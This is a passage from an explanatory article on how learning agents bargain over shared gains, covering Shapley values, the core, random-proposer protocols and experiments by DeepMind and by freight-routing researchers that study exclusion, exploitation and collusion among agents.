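# Exclusion and exploitation among learning agents that bargain over shared gains

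## Coalitions, bargaining and learning agents: the concepts

Coalitional bargaining arises when several parties can gain more together than apart and have to settle at the same time who takes part and how much each participant gets. Political parties bargain this way to form a government when none of them has a majority. Companies do it when they pool orders or delivery routes. Software agents can also do it on behalf of the people or firms that run them, and some of these agents start with no bargaining strategy and learn one by trial and error.

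Game theory has two approaches to this problem. Cooperative game theory starts from what every possible group could earn and looks for fair or stable divisions, without modeling the order in which players act. Noncooperative bargaining theory specifies the moves, including who may make an offer and what follows a refusal, and derives what self-interested players would do. Research on learning agents needs both, because an agent can only learn from moves it makes, while researchers usually judge the resulting split by the standards of cooperative theory.

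### What a group can earn and how it might share it

A coalition is a group of agents that agree to work together and share what they gain. If A and B agree and C does not, the coalition is {A, B}. The grand coalition contains every agent. The characteristic function, written v(S), gives the total gain that each possible coalition S can achieve. If a prize of 1 goes to any majority of three agents, v is 0 for an agent alone, 1 for any pair, and 1 for all three.

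In a game like this, where a coalition either succeeds or fails, a minimal winning coalition is one that succeeds but would fail if any one member left. Every pair qualifies here. The grand coalition also wins, but it is not minimal because it would still win if any one member left. A member's size can be a misleading guide to how many minimal winning coalitions it can join. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a small party holds 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can govern, so the small party has as many routes into government as either large party.

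The Shapley value is an agent's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. For n agents,

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)].

In the majority game, whoever arrives second turns a losing group into a winning one. Each agent arrives second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, as does each party in the parliament. The Shapley value serves as a standard of fairness because, as Bachrach and colleagues explain, it is the only measure that satisfies a small set of axioms. Two of these axioms require that agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share, and that an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.

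The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members by breaking away. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, illustrates it with a market for gloves. A and B each own a left glove, C owns the only right glove, and a matched pair is worth 1. The core contains a single division, which gives everything to C and nothing to A or B. If A received even 0.1, B and C would share 0.9, but they could leave and share 1. The Shapley value, a standard of fairness, gives C only 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, so a division can be fair by that standard and still be unstable.

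The core of the majority game is empty, meaning that no division is stable. Equal thirds are unstable because A and B could drop C and take a half each. That division is also unstable, because C could then offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. In general, a stable division would have to give each pair at least 1. Adding these three conditions counts every agent twice, so twice the total would have to be at least 3, but the total is only 1. Because no division is stable, the outcome depends on the bargaining procedure.

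### The random-proposer protocol

One widely used bargaining procedure comes from political science. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models legislators who make proposals and vote on them in sequence. *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers* (Okada, 1996) extends the idea to coalitions in general. The protocol works as follows.

1. Chance picks one of the agents still in the negotiation, in the simplest version with equal probability. This agent is the proposer.
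2. The proposer names a coalition that includes itself and a split of that coalition's gain among its members.
3. The other members of the named coalition, the responders, accept or reject in turn.
4. If all of them accept, the coalition forms and its members take their shares and leave. Any remaining agents may carry on among themselves. In a game of three, the one agent left over has nobody to join and gets nothing.
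5. If any responder rejects, nobody receives anything in that round and the procedure returns to step 1.

Rewards lose value with each round of delay. The discount factor, d, is the fraction of value that remains after one more round. With d = 0.9, a prize of 1 is worth 0.9 after one refusal and 0.81 after two.

Choosing the proposer at random in step 1 weakens responders. In a rival design, the first agent to reject an offer becomes the next proposer and so can always make a counter-offer, whereas random selection gives that agent only a chance to do so. Okada (2014), in *Cooperation and Institution in Games*, a review of this literature, points out that a responder who refuses may fail to become the next proposer and may also be left out of the next coalition. Responders therefore settle for less, and proposers do better by making an acceptable offer at once. However, very patient agents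 form the grand coalition with an equal split only if no smaller coalition earns more per member.

### Three agents divide 1 by majority

Let V be an agent's expected payoff from the majority game before a proposer is chosen at random. V is the same for all three agents because their positions are identical. Suppose that the proposer chooses its partner by a coin toss and that no agent penalizes another for past offers.

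If chance picks A, A needs one more agent to agree. If B refuses A's offer, the game starts again one round later, which is worth d × V to B today. B will therefore accept d × V and refuse anything less, and so will C. A gives one of them d × V, keeps 1 − d × V, and gives the other nothing, because including a second partner would take another d × V from A's share without adding to the prize.

Seen from the start, each agent has a 1/3 chance of being the proposer. Someone else proposes with probability 2/3, and half the time the coin toss favours this agent, so it has a 1/3 chance of being the partner. That leaves a 1/3 chance of being outside. Hence

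V = 1/3 × (1 − dV) + 1/3 × dV + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

The proposer offers one partner d/3, keeps 1 − d/3 and leaves the remaining agent with nothing. With d = 0.9, the split when A proposes is 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A cannot do better, because offering 0.3 to each of the others would leave it with 0.4, and an offer of 0.29 would be refused, leaving A with an expected share worth 0.3. No agent gains by changing only its own behaviour, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

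The pattern holds in larger groups. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) give the general formula in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*. With an odd number n of legislators, the proposer keeps 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n), half of the others get d/n each, and the rest get nothing. In a chamber of 101 with d = 0.9, the proposer would keep about 0.55, fifty members would get just under 0.01 each, and the other fifty would get nothing.

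An agent's expected share is what it receives on average over many games, and its realised share is what it receives in one particular game. In the three-agent game, the expected share is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 1/3, which is the Shapley value, but the realised share is 0.7, 0.3 or 0. Every game therefore leaves one agent with nothing, even though all three have equal expected shares, and someone who audits only the averages will miss this exclusion. How much this matters depends on how often the agents meet. Over 100 games, an agent's average share will typically fall within about 0.03 of 1/3, but an agent that bargains only once has a one-in-three chance of getting nothing.

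Averages also hide the effect of the rules. If all three agents had to agree, by the same reasoning the proposer would get 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. If instead a majority sufficed but everyone learned one round ahead who would propose, the proposer could take everything, as Ali and colleagues prove for a broad class of such games. Suppose A is proposing and everyone knows B will propose next. C expects B to take the whole prize then, so C would gain nothing by waiting and will accept practically nothing from A now.

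| Rule, with d = 0.9 | Proposer | Partner | Remaining agent | Expected share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, next proposer unknown | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Unanimity, next proposer unknown | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| Majority, next proposer announced | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

These figures apply to players who calculate perfectly, which people do not. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which the first proposer's share in three-round games did not vary with how predictable the order of proposers was. The first proposer's share fell as the number of rounds rose, and outcomes became more equal as the game became more complex. These last two results contradict theory.

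The calculation assumed stationarity, meaning that agents ignore past offers and votes. Ali and colleagues note that theorists make this assumption because, without it, any division among five or more sufficiently patient players can be an equilibrium. An agent that remembers earlier rounds need not behave in a stationary way, so the 0.7, 0.3, 0 split is best read as a benchmark for learning agents. A departure from it does not by itself show a fault in the learning.

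### How agents learn to bargain

In reinforcement learning, an agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. *Theoretical Principles of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Coalitional Bargaining games* (Cipolina-Kun, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under some assumptions, bargaining games are a special case of the stochastic games that researchers in multi-agent learning already study.

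Mak, Xu and colleagues trained agents on Okada's protocol, and their paper *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (2023) explains the basic update. The agent plays a batch of games and records the situations it met, the actions it took and the rewards it got. It then makes each action more or less probable in proportion to the reward that followed, usually after subtracting a baseline such as its average reward. Suppose an agent has been averaging 0.33 in the majority game. It proposes to keep 0.7 and its partner accepts. This reward is 0.37 above its average, so the update makes that proposal more likely. In another game it demands 0.95, is refused, and ends up outside the coalition that forms next. Its reward of 0 is 0.33 below its average, so the update makes that demand less likely. An agent that nobody approached made no move in that game, so it learns nothing directly from being excluded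 under this update.

Independent learners are agents that each update their behaviour from their own reward while the others do the same, and each treats the others as part of its surroundings. Mak and colleagues note that the update aims at the best policy assuming that everyone else's policy stays fixed, which is false during training. The textbook chapter *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games* (2024) describes the result as a moving target. An agent adapts to the others, but they also adapt to it, so the situation it adapted to no longer exists.

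A responder in the majority game faces this problem because the value of refusing depends on how everyone will behave in the next round. Suppose that early in training the agents are erratic and half of all proposals fail. With d = 0.9, the resulting delays shrink the prize, and a refusal is worth about 0.27. Once the agents have learned to agree at once, it is worth 0.3. An offer of 0.28 is therefore worth accepting early in training but not later, although the game is the same. Some methods, known as opponent shaping, try to exploit this dependence by taking into account how an agent's actions change what the others learn.

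Such a process is not guaranteed to end in an equilibrium. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games*, all known proofs of convergence cover restricted kinds of game and mostly apply to specific algorithms; one of the better-known results covers only two agents with two actions each. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoffs, as is normally the case for independent learners, the learning process is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even when the game has only one. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the theorem concerns only rules without memory or randomness, and that a rule with both can find certain equilibria.

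In rock-paper-scissors, the learning rule can determine whether players settle at the only equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time. Garrido-Merchán ran two copies of a standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have scored well so far. They started near the equilibrium and drifted away, and after 2,000 steps one player's probability of choosing rock had fallen from 0.4 to 0.14. Play averaged over a long run does still approach the equilibrium. A different algorithm, illustrated in the textbook chapter, spirals inwards to the equilibrium on the same game. A snapshot of bargaining agents at the end of training may therefore show them in the middle of a cycle.

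Agents that do settle on stable choices may settle on poor ones. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both pursue a stag and 3 each if both pursue hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1. Both hunting stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Garrido-Merchán calculated where two learners end up if they revise their choices one at a time and make occasional mistakes. As the mistakes become rare, the learners spend almost all their time hunting hares, because a hare hunter loses less when the partner errs. A bargainer could similarly come to accept poor offers if it learned its habits when refusing was especially risky.

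### Exclusion, exploitation and collusion

Three kinds of bad outcome for an agent are easy to confuse, and they call for different evidence.

**Exclusion** is an outcome in which an agent that could have added value is outside the coalition and gets none of its gains. In the 0.7, 0.3, 0 split, C is excluded, although it could have completed a winning pair with either of the others. Exclusion wastes nothing here, since two agents earn as much as three, but in other games it can reduce the total gain. In *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games*, Okada (2012) classified the equilibria of three-agent games in which the grand coalition is worth strictly more than any pair. The classification includes inefficient equilibria when the core is empty, in which smaller coalitions form and part of the possible gain is lost.

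Excluding someone can be rational under the rules. In the majority game, a proposer earns the most by leaving out C, so a learner that does this need not have malfunctioned, and more training may only make it exclude C more reliably. The rules are therefore the place to look for a remedy. An experiment in Fuad Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) also suggests that the rules matter. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each instructed to do the best for its own group. In the games where interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and every one left some group worse off than if the vote had failed. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed. Both benefited everyone, but the other 22 votes produced no gain for anyone.

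In the same experiments, some exclusion was a mistake. In one game under unanimity, played by the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B, a failed vote would give the proposer's group 41 points and the other two groups 42 each. The proposer offered a plan that would have given its own group 77 points and the others 33 and 71, and the group that stood to lose nine points vetoed it. Another available plan would have given the proposer's group 57 points and also left both other groups better off than a failed vote. The rejected offer would have made sense under majority rule, but because the vote had to be unanimous, it left the proposer's group with 16 points fewer than the other plan would have given it. Telling rational exclusion from a failure of learning or judgement requires checking whether leaving the other agent out was the proposer's best move under the rules in force.

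**Exploitation** is behaviour that raises one agent's share by taking advantage of another's willingness to cooperate or concede. Suppose B has learned to accept any positive offer, and A discovers this and offers 0.05. B is in the coalition, so it has not been excluded, but it receives far less than the 0.3 it could expect by refusing if the others played as in the calculation above. Whether an agent is exploited depends more on what it could get by refusing than on the size of the offer. When everyone knows that B will propose next, C also accepts almost nothing, but it would get nothing by refusing. C's weakness comes from the rules, and C could not fix it by behaving differently.

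**Collusion** is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others outside the arrangement. Let A and B agree always to choose each other as partners, while C, when its turn to propose comes, picks one of them by coin toss. If a is the expected share of A, and also of B, then

a = 1/3 × (1 − da) + 1/3 × da + 1/6 × da, which gives a = 2/(6 − d).

With d = 0.9, A and B now expect 0.39 each and C only 0.22, and C is outside the coalition in two games out of three instead of one. The pact can't be detected from a single game, because A might take about 0.65, B 0.35 and C nothing, much as in honest play. It can be detected over many games from who chooses whom and from average payoffs that have moved away from 1/3.

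The pact also goes against each partner's immediate interest. When A proposes, it must offer B 0.35 to get its agreement, while C would accept 0.19 because its prospects are now worse. A gives up about 0.16 each time it keeps to the pact, so the pact needs something to sustain it, such as a binding contract or the expectation that B would retaliate in later games.

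## Five agents forming a winning team: DeepMind's 2020 negotiation experiment

In 2020, Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind trained small neural networks to bargain over who would join a team and how its members would divide a fixed reward. They compared each network's average earnings with its Shapley value. The two were close, and the researchers described the outcomes as consistent with fair division. However, the rules gave nothing to anyone outside the winning team, and readers cannot tell from an average over thousands of games how often each network was left out.

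### Weights, a threshold and the power they give

The underlying problem was a weighted voting game, in which each agent has a weight and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed threshold. The parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats is one example, with a threshold of 50. DeepMind's version had five agents and a threshold of 15, and the researchers drew the weights from a bell curve centred on 6. If all five weights were 6, every pair would lose with 12 and every trio would win with 18. The random variation makes some pairs strong enough to win without a third member, which creates differences in bargaining power.

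Bachrach and colleagues call a set of weights a board and illustrate the game with the board 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. If each agent is named by its weight, the winning pairs are 6 and 9, 7 and 8, 7 and 9, and 8 and 9. Every trio also wins. Agent 5 cannot win in any pair, and only two winning teams, {5, 6, 7} and {5, 6, 8}, would lose if it left.

An agent's Shapley value depends on how often it turns a losing group into a winning one across the 120 orders in which the five agents could join. Since every trio wins, an agent can do this only by joining second or third.

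- Agent 5 never does so by arriving second. Arriving third, it does so after 6 and 7 or after 6 and 8, and each of these happens in 4 orders. Its Shapley value is 8/120, or 1/15.
- Agent 9 does so by arriving second after 6, 7 or 8, which covers 18 orders. It also does so by arriving third after any of the five losing pairs among the other agents, which covers another 20. Its Shapley value is 38/120, or about 0.317.

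By the same count, agent 6 has a Shapley value of 0.15, and agents 7 and 8 have 0.233 each. Agents 7 and 8 have equal power despite their different weights because they are interchangeable in every team. Agent 9 has less than twice the weight of agent 5 but nearly five times its Shapley value.

### Two ways to negotiate

The first version of the game, Propose-Accept, uses the random-proposer protocol, except that the game ends with the first agreement. The proposer must name a winning team and divide the reward in whole units. If the proposal is refused, the game continues to another round with a fixed probability p and the same total reward. Otherwise, it ends and no one gets anything. For an agent that cares only about its average reward, p works like a discount factor.

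The second version, Team Patches, replaces offers with movement. The agents start in the middle of a 15-by-15 grid that contains a few coloured patches. Each agent walks around and sets a demand, the smallest share of the reward it will take. The game ends when the agents standing on one patch have enough weight to win and their demands add up to no more than the reward. If this does not happen within 100 steps, everyone gets nothing.

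In an example from the paper, the reward is 7 units. Agents 7 and 8 stand on the red patch and demand 3 and 4, so they win. Agents 6 and 9 stand on the blue patch and have enough weight, but they demand 4 each, which totals one unit more than the reward. They and agent 5, which is alone on the green patch, get nothing.

Each agent learned independently. In Propose-Accept, its network estimated how much reward an action would eventually bring and corrected the estimate as rewards came in. The researchers did not program in any idea of fairness or any bargaining tactic. In the main set-up, the agents trained for 500,000 games on 150 boards and the researchers tested them on 50 others, so the agents had to learn a way of bargaining that also worked on boards with new weights.

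### Average rewards and the Shapley value

To compare earnings with the Shapley value, Bachrach and colleagues used 20 boards and averaged over 200 separate runs for Propose-Accept and 100 for Team Patches. In both versions, agents with higher Shapley values earned more, and most averages were close to the Shapley value. The similar results are striking because the two procedures are so different, and the Shapley value depends only on which teams can win, not on how they bargain.

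Agents' earnings matched their Shapley values less closely on boards where some agents had much more power than others. Strong agents still earned more than weak ones on those boards, but the difference was smaller than the difference between their Shapley values.

The main test excluded boards on which all five agents had equal power. When the researchers included them, the match improved, and most averages were close to 0.2. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because five interchangeable agents that usually reach agreement will each average close to 0.2 over enough separate runs, however they treat one another in a single game.

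Distance also affected the outcome. In one test in Team Patches, the researchers started the heaviest agent anywhere from the edge of a patch to ten squares away, while the others started near a patch. When the heavy agent started close, it could begin negotiating early and demand a large share. Its share fell sharply as the distance grew, because the others had time to form a team before it arrived. On the board 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, for instance, agents 7 and 8 can form a team without waiting for agent 9. The Shapley value doesn't reflect this effect, because the characteristic function doesn't include distances.

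### Why the averages were more equal than the Shapley value

Bachrach and colleagues tested whether the gap on unequal boards arose because the agents could not work out how strong they were. Calculating Shapley values in weighted voting games becomes very hard as the number of agents grows. But a network smaller than the agents' own, trained to predict Shapley values from weights, did well on boards it had not seen. The researchers also retrained the bargaining agents while showing them everyone's Shapley value at every step, and the same gap appeared.

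The researchers concluded that the learning process was the cause. Each agent was trying to increase its own reward, with no incentive to reach its "fair" share, while the other agents kept changing. An agent may have failed to find a strong policy, or the group may have settled on a different outcome.

The bargaining rules offer another explanation, which doesn't require that the agents failed to learn. Bachrach and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for a version of Propose-Accept with a fixed, known number of rounds by reasoning backwards from the last one. In the last round, a refusal leaves everyone with nothing, so a responder will accept a single unit. The proposer therefore chooses the smallest team that can win, gives each partner one unit and keeps the rest.

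The paper's example has a reward of 20 units, a threshold of 1, two agents of weight 0.4 and three of weight 0.2. A heavy agent that proposes in the last round needs two partners, so it keeps 18 units and gives them 1 each. The other two agents get nothing. In the round before, an agent will accept only an offer that beats what it can expect from the last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. With ten rounds, each heavy agent gets an average of 0.315 of the reward and each light agent 0.124, compared with Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.133.

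The same reasoning applies to the board 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the last round, agents 6 to 9 each need one partner and keep 19 of 20 units when they propose, while agent 5 needs two and keeps 18. Every agent is equally likely to propose, so if proposers choose at random among their winning teams with the fewest members, average shares range only from 0.18 for agent 5 to 0.215 for agent 9, even though each individual split is about as unequal as the rules allow.

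An open-ended game with p = 0.9 leads to a less extreme version of this result. Suppose that agents 6 and 9 always choose each other as partners, that 7 and 8 do the same, and that agent 5 picks any two of the others at random. Ignore the rounding to whole units, and let y be the expected share of each of the agents 6 to 9. Each of them proposes in a fifth of games and pays its partner 0.9y, the value of refusing. Each receives an offer in another three-tenths of games, a fifth from its usual partner and a tenth from agent 5. Hence

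y = 1/5 × (1 − 0.9y) + 3/10 × 0.9y, which gives y = 0.22.

Agent 5 gets a share only when it proposes, and it must then give shares to two partners, so its expected share is 1/5 × (1 − 1.8y) = 0.12. No agent can do better by changing its own behaviour. Every partner who can complete a team alone requires the same share, and no other agent chooses agent 5, because a team that needs it must also give a share to a third member.

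| Agent's weight | Can win in a pair with | Shapley value | Expected share, last round | Expected share, open-ended game | Games left out, open-ended game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | nobody | 0.067 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 80% |
| 6 | 9 | 0.150 | 0.198 | 0.220 | 50% |
| 7 | 8, 9 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.220 | 50% |
| 8 | 7, 9 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.220 | 50% |
| 9 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.317 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 50% |

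On this board, then, the average payoffs of agents that played the protocol perfectly would also be more equal than their Shapley values. This is because the protocol gives weak and strong agents the same chance to propose, and a strong agent that asks for more than its rivals loses places on teams to them.

The equilibrium is also more equal than the Shapley value in a game that *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) analyses for a laboratory experiment. Four players hold 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and five votes are needed to divide 120 points. The players average about 45, 30, 30 and 15 points in equilibrium, while their Shapley values are 50, 30, 30 and 10. In DeepMind's own ten-round example, however, the equilibrium was slightly less equal than the Shapley value.

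Bachrach and colleagues calculated ten-round equilibria for boards drawn the same way as those in the main test and found that these equilibria correlated strongly with the Shapley values. They inferred that the learned outcomes must correlate with the equilibria too. Comparing the two directly on the most unequal boards would have been more informative, because it could have shown how close the agents came to good play there.

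### Who gets left out

The table also shows why the match with the Shapley value doesn't establish whether the agents treated one another fairly. In the open-ended equilibrium, agent 5's expected share is almost twice its Shapley value, yet it gets nothing in four out of five games and about 0.6 of the reward in the rest. The other four agents are left out half the time. When they take part, they get about 0.8 of the reward as proposers and 0.2 as partners.

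Agents with equal power can still be excluded. On a board where every trio wins and no pair does, a minimal winning coalition always leaves out two of the five agents. Each agent can still average 0.2 across games, which is its Shapley value. So on the boards where the experiment's averages best matched the Shapley values, every game could have excluded two agents.

Bachrach and colleagues did not report how often each agent ended up outside the winning team, but a later experiment with three agents gives some idea. In *Deep reinforcement learning with emergent communication for coalitional negotiation games*, Chen, Yang and Su (2022) rebuilt the DeepMind agent and had it bargain with learners of their own design. About 66% of the agreements were between two agents and left the third with nothing, while the rest included all three.

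Chen and colleagues then let the proposer attach a short message to its offer. The messages were non-binding strings of three symbols from a set of five, with no preset meaning. With messages, the share of two-agent agreements rose to 89.5%, and agreement took fewer rounds. Communication can therefore make bargaining faster and also make exclusion more common. A two-agent team needs only one other agent to accept, and it divides the gains among fewer members.

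Something similar happened when two of these learners bargained with a hand-written program that could send only one fixed message. Once the learners could use messages freely, they teamed up with each other more often and with the program less often. Chen and colleagues describe this as a more stable cooperative relationship. The evidence does not establish that the learners colluded against the program, although the result resembles collusion. They may simply have found it easier to reach agreement with each other. To show that they favoured each other, we would need a case in which they passed over a better deal with the program.

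### Learners against hand-written bargainers

DeepMind's researchers also wanted to know whether their agents bargained well, so they wrote two simple bots. Each bot picked a winning team at random and proposed a division of the reward, one in proportion to the members' weights and the other in proportion to their Shapley values. When a bot received an offer exactly equal to its share under its own rule, it accepted half the time, and it accepted better offers more often.

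The researchers put one bot at a time in a group with four learners and rotated it through all five seats. The bot that used weights earned an average of 0.178 of the reward, and the one that used Shapley values earned 0.185. Five agents sharing one reward can average at most 0.2 each, so the bots fell about 11% and 8% short. Learners in the same seats did significantly better in groups without a bot.

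A bot that aimed at Shapley shares thus earned less than learners with no such aim, partly because it often invited more partners than it needed. It also turned down half of the offers that met its standard, each time risking that the game would end or that another team would form. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed bot might beat their learners.

The learners may also have taken advantage of the bots. According to the description of this test, the learners trained alongside the bot, but according to another part of the paper, they met bots only after training. The Shapley-based bot earned 0.185 against learners that had trained with it and 0.188 against learners that had trained with the weight-based bot. The difference is small, but we would expect it if some of the learners' advantage came from knowing their opponent's habits.

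Chen and colleagues describe the mechanism in a game with weights 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 3. The agent with weight 2 is in a very strong position because every winning team needs it. When proposing to one partner from this position, a bot that divides by weight asks for only two-thirds of the reward, while a bot that divides by Shapley value asks for 80%. The learners accepted the weight-based bot's offers when it asked for too little and refused when it asked for too much. This is a mild form of exploitation, because the bot stuck to a rule that undervalued its position and the learners kept the difference.

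### How people play similar games

People in laboratory experiments also leave others out. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled data from all experiments through 2018 on majority bargaining under Baron and Ferejohn's rules. The most common outcome was a minimal winning coalition, proposers demanded more than the others, and most groups agreed without delay. Experience and communication brought people closer to the theoretical equilibrium, so messages pushed them in roughly the same direction as Chen and colleagues' learners.

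People differ from the theory mainly in how they divide the prize within the coalition. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, students at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine bargained in groups of three, and two votes were enough to pass a proposal. The researchers varied how many rounds a game could last. When the order of proposers was predictable, the first proposer should have been able to take at least 95% of the prize. In the first offers that were accepted, proposers kept much less on average.

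| Rounds | Caltech: first proposer's share | Irvine: first proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 61% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 43% |

The closest parallel to Propose-Accept is a three-round treatment at Irvine in which nobody knew who would propose next. In theory, the proposer should get 67% and a single partner the rest. Proposers actually got 41%, and only 36% of first proposals left one person with little or nothing. In the simplest games, which lasted one round, 68% of proposals at Irvine and 86% at Caltech excluded someone in this way.

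A more equal split could still leave someone out. In three-round games with a predictable order, around 40% of accepted first offers at both universities gave two people half each and the third nothing, so the third person was no better off than in the 0.7, 0.3 and 0 split of the majority game. Another 39% of accepted offers at Irvine, and 15% at Caltech, divided the prize equally among all three.

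The voting records suggest that proposers had selfish reasons to be generous. In one-round games, people voted according to their own share and the strength of their position, and inequality itself made no difference. In three-round games, where it was hard to tell who was in a strong position, they also voted against unequal proposals. The researchers used these votes to estimate which offer would have earned the first proposer the most. At Caltech, that offer gave the proposer 76% of the prize in one-round games but only 53% in three-round games, close to what proposers actually asked for. A learning agent has the same incentive, because its most profitable offer depends on what its partners have learned to reject.

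People also respond to different voting weights roughly as theory predicts. Drouvelis and colleagues started with three players who held 3, 2 and 2 votes and needed 4 to pass a proposal, so any two could win. They then added a fourth player with 1 vote and raised the requirement to 5. The newcomer's vote can't replace the support that the player with 3 votes needs from one of the players with 2. But those two can no longer win together without the newcomer, so the player with 3 votes becomes more valuable to them. In theory, the change raises that player's average from 40 to 44.75 points out of 120, and the students in that role also earned more on average.

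People remember how others have treated them, unlike the players in a stationary equilibrium. Baranski and Morton found that after a proposal failed, people retaliated against its proposer and supporters. Proposers who expect this have a reason to ask for less.

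## Freight carriers sharing delivery routes: when two partners leave out a third

In DeepMind's game, every winning team earned the same reward, so leaving out a spare agent didn't reduce the total. When freight carriers pool their deliveries, a third partner usually adds to the total gain, and some of that gain can be lost if it is left out. Mak and colleagues, mainly at the University of Cambridge, trained three software agents to bargain in this situation. Heavy trucks in the UK use about 61% of their weight capacity and run empty for 30% of the distance they drive. Earlier research found that pooling saves 4% to 46% of costs, but few companies take part, partly because a fair division of the savings is hard to calculate.

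### What carriers gain by pooling deliveries

Each carrier in the experiment has one truck, one depot and three customers. A delivery earns 1 unit of revenue, and the cost is the distance driven. In the paper's worked example, the three carriers drive a total distance of 3.35 when they work alone, and make profits of 1.58, 2 and 2.07. If they pool their customers and redraw the routes, the total distance falls to 2.47. The difference of 0.88 is the gain from collaboration.

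The carriers have to pay one another afterwards because the new plan does not spread the work evenly. Carrier 1 makes only one delivery under it, and its profit before these payments drops from 1.58 to 0.88. Each coalition member therefore receives what it would have earned alone plus a share of the gain, and the members bargain only over that share. A carrier outside the coalition keeps only its original profit.

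The characteristic function for the example is

v(123) = 0.88, v(12) = 0.76, v(13) = 0.24, v(23) = 0.01.

If members always share equally, carriers 1 and 2 get 0.38 each as a pair but only 0.29 each in a trio with carrier 3. Carrier 3 would add 0.12 to the pair's total and receive 0.29, so the other two do better without it.

The Shapley value gives carrier 3 a small share, 0.082, which is the average of what the carrier adds across the six possible orders of joining. It adds 0.24 when it joins after carrier 1 alone, 0.01 when it joins after carrier 2 alone, 0.12 in each of the two orders in which it joins last, and nothing in the two in which it joins first. The same calculation gives 0.457 to carrier 1 and 0.342 to carrier 2.

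Leaving out carrier 3 wastes 0.12. Including it and splitting the gains 0.42, 0.42 and 0.04 would leave all three carriers better off than the pair's deal. Whether self-interested bargainers would reach such a split depends on what carrier 3 can expect if it refuses.

### Three agents bargain over a map

The agents used the random-proposer protocol with a discount factor of 0.95. The depots formed an equilateral triangle, and the researchers drew new customer locations at random for every game. In some games the customers lay close to their own carrier's depot, which left little to gain from pooling, while in others the delivery areas overlapped heavily.

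The agents saw a map of every depot and customer, labelled by owner, along with the current offer and responses. A proposer named its partners and a percentage for each member. The agents did not see the characteristic function, which gives the value of every possible coalition. Calculating it means finding the shortest routes for each coalition, and the number of coalitions roughly doubles with each extra carrier. According to Mak and colleagues, methods that need all these values become impractical with more than six carriers. In their agents' bargaining, only the coalition that reached agreement needed a new route plan. The agents settled 512 cases in 3 seconds, while calculating the full set of values took 24.3 seconds.

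The researchers first created a million example cases, calculated the total profit for one coalition in each, and trained a neural network to predict it. They then built parts of that network into the agents. The agents could therefore bargain over a new case without knowing its coalition values, but only because the researchers had already calculated a million values for similar cases.

Mak and colleagues trained the agents in ten independent runs of about 20 million games each, with at most ten rounds per game. In DeepMind's game, which has a fixed number of rounds, the limit weakens responders in the last round. To avoid this, Mak and colleagues credited agents still bargaining at the limit with an estimate of what they would have gained by continuing.

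Learning went through three phases. In the first, proposers claimed most of the gain, up to 90%, and responders sometimes accepted. Responders then learned to refuse more often, which made the bargaining longer. After about 300 rounds of training, each covering 2,048 games, agents agreed quickly again, but on unequal terms. In the second phase, responders learned that they could do better by refusing and perhaps making the next proposal themselves, which pushed proposers towards more equal offers. In the third, proposers offered nearly equal shares and agents agreed after an average of 1.03 bargaining rounds, compared with about 1.8 for agents that act at random.

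Proposers that claimed 90% early on were exploiting the responders. When the trio is clearly the best coalition, a responder that refuses can expect about a third of the gain in the next round, which is worth 32% today. A responder that accepted 5% was therefore giving up most of what it could expect from refusing. The exploitation ended once responders learned that refusing was worth more.

At the end of training, the agents proposed what Mak and colleagues call the correct coalition 77% of the time and fell short of the best choice by an average of 3.9%. Raising the limit to 30 rounds barely changed these figures. Removing the discount lowered the success rate to 68%, a drop the researchers attribute to noisier rewards.

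### What Okada proved about equal shares

Mak and colleagues say Okada proved that "agents will cooperate by sharing gains equally in our setting", and they treat the near-equal offers as confirmation that their agents learned correctly. Okada's 1996 theorem is narrower than that. As Okada, in *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*, restates it, sufficiently patient agents agree at once to form the grand coalition and share equally if and only if no smaller coalition earns more per member:

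v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s for every coalition S,

where N is the grand coalition, n is the number of agents and s is the number of members of S. This is the same as requiring that the equal division lie in the core.

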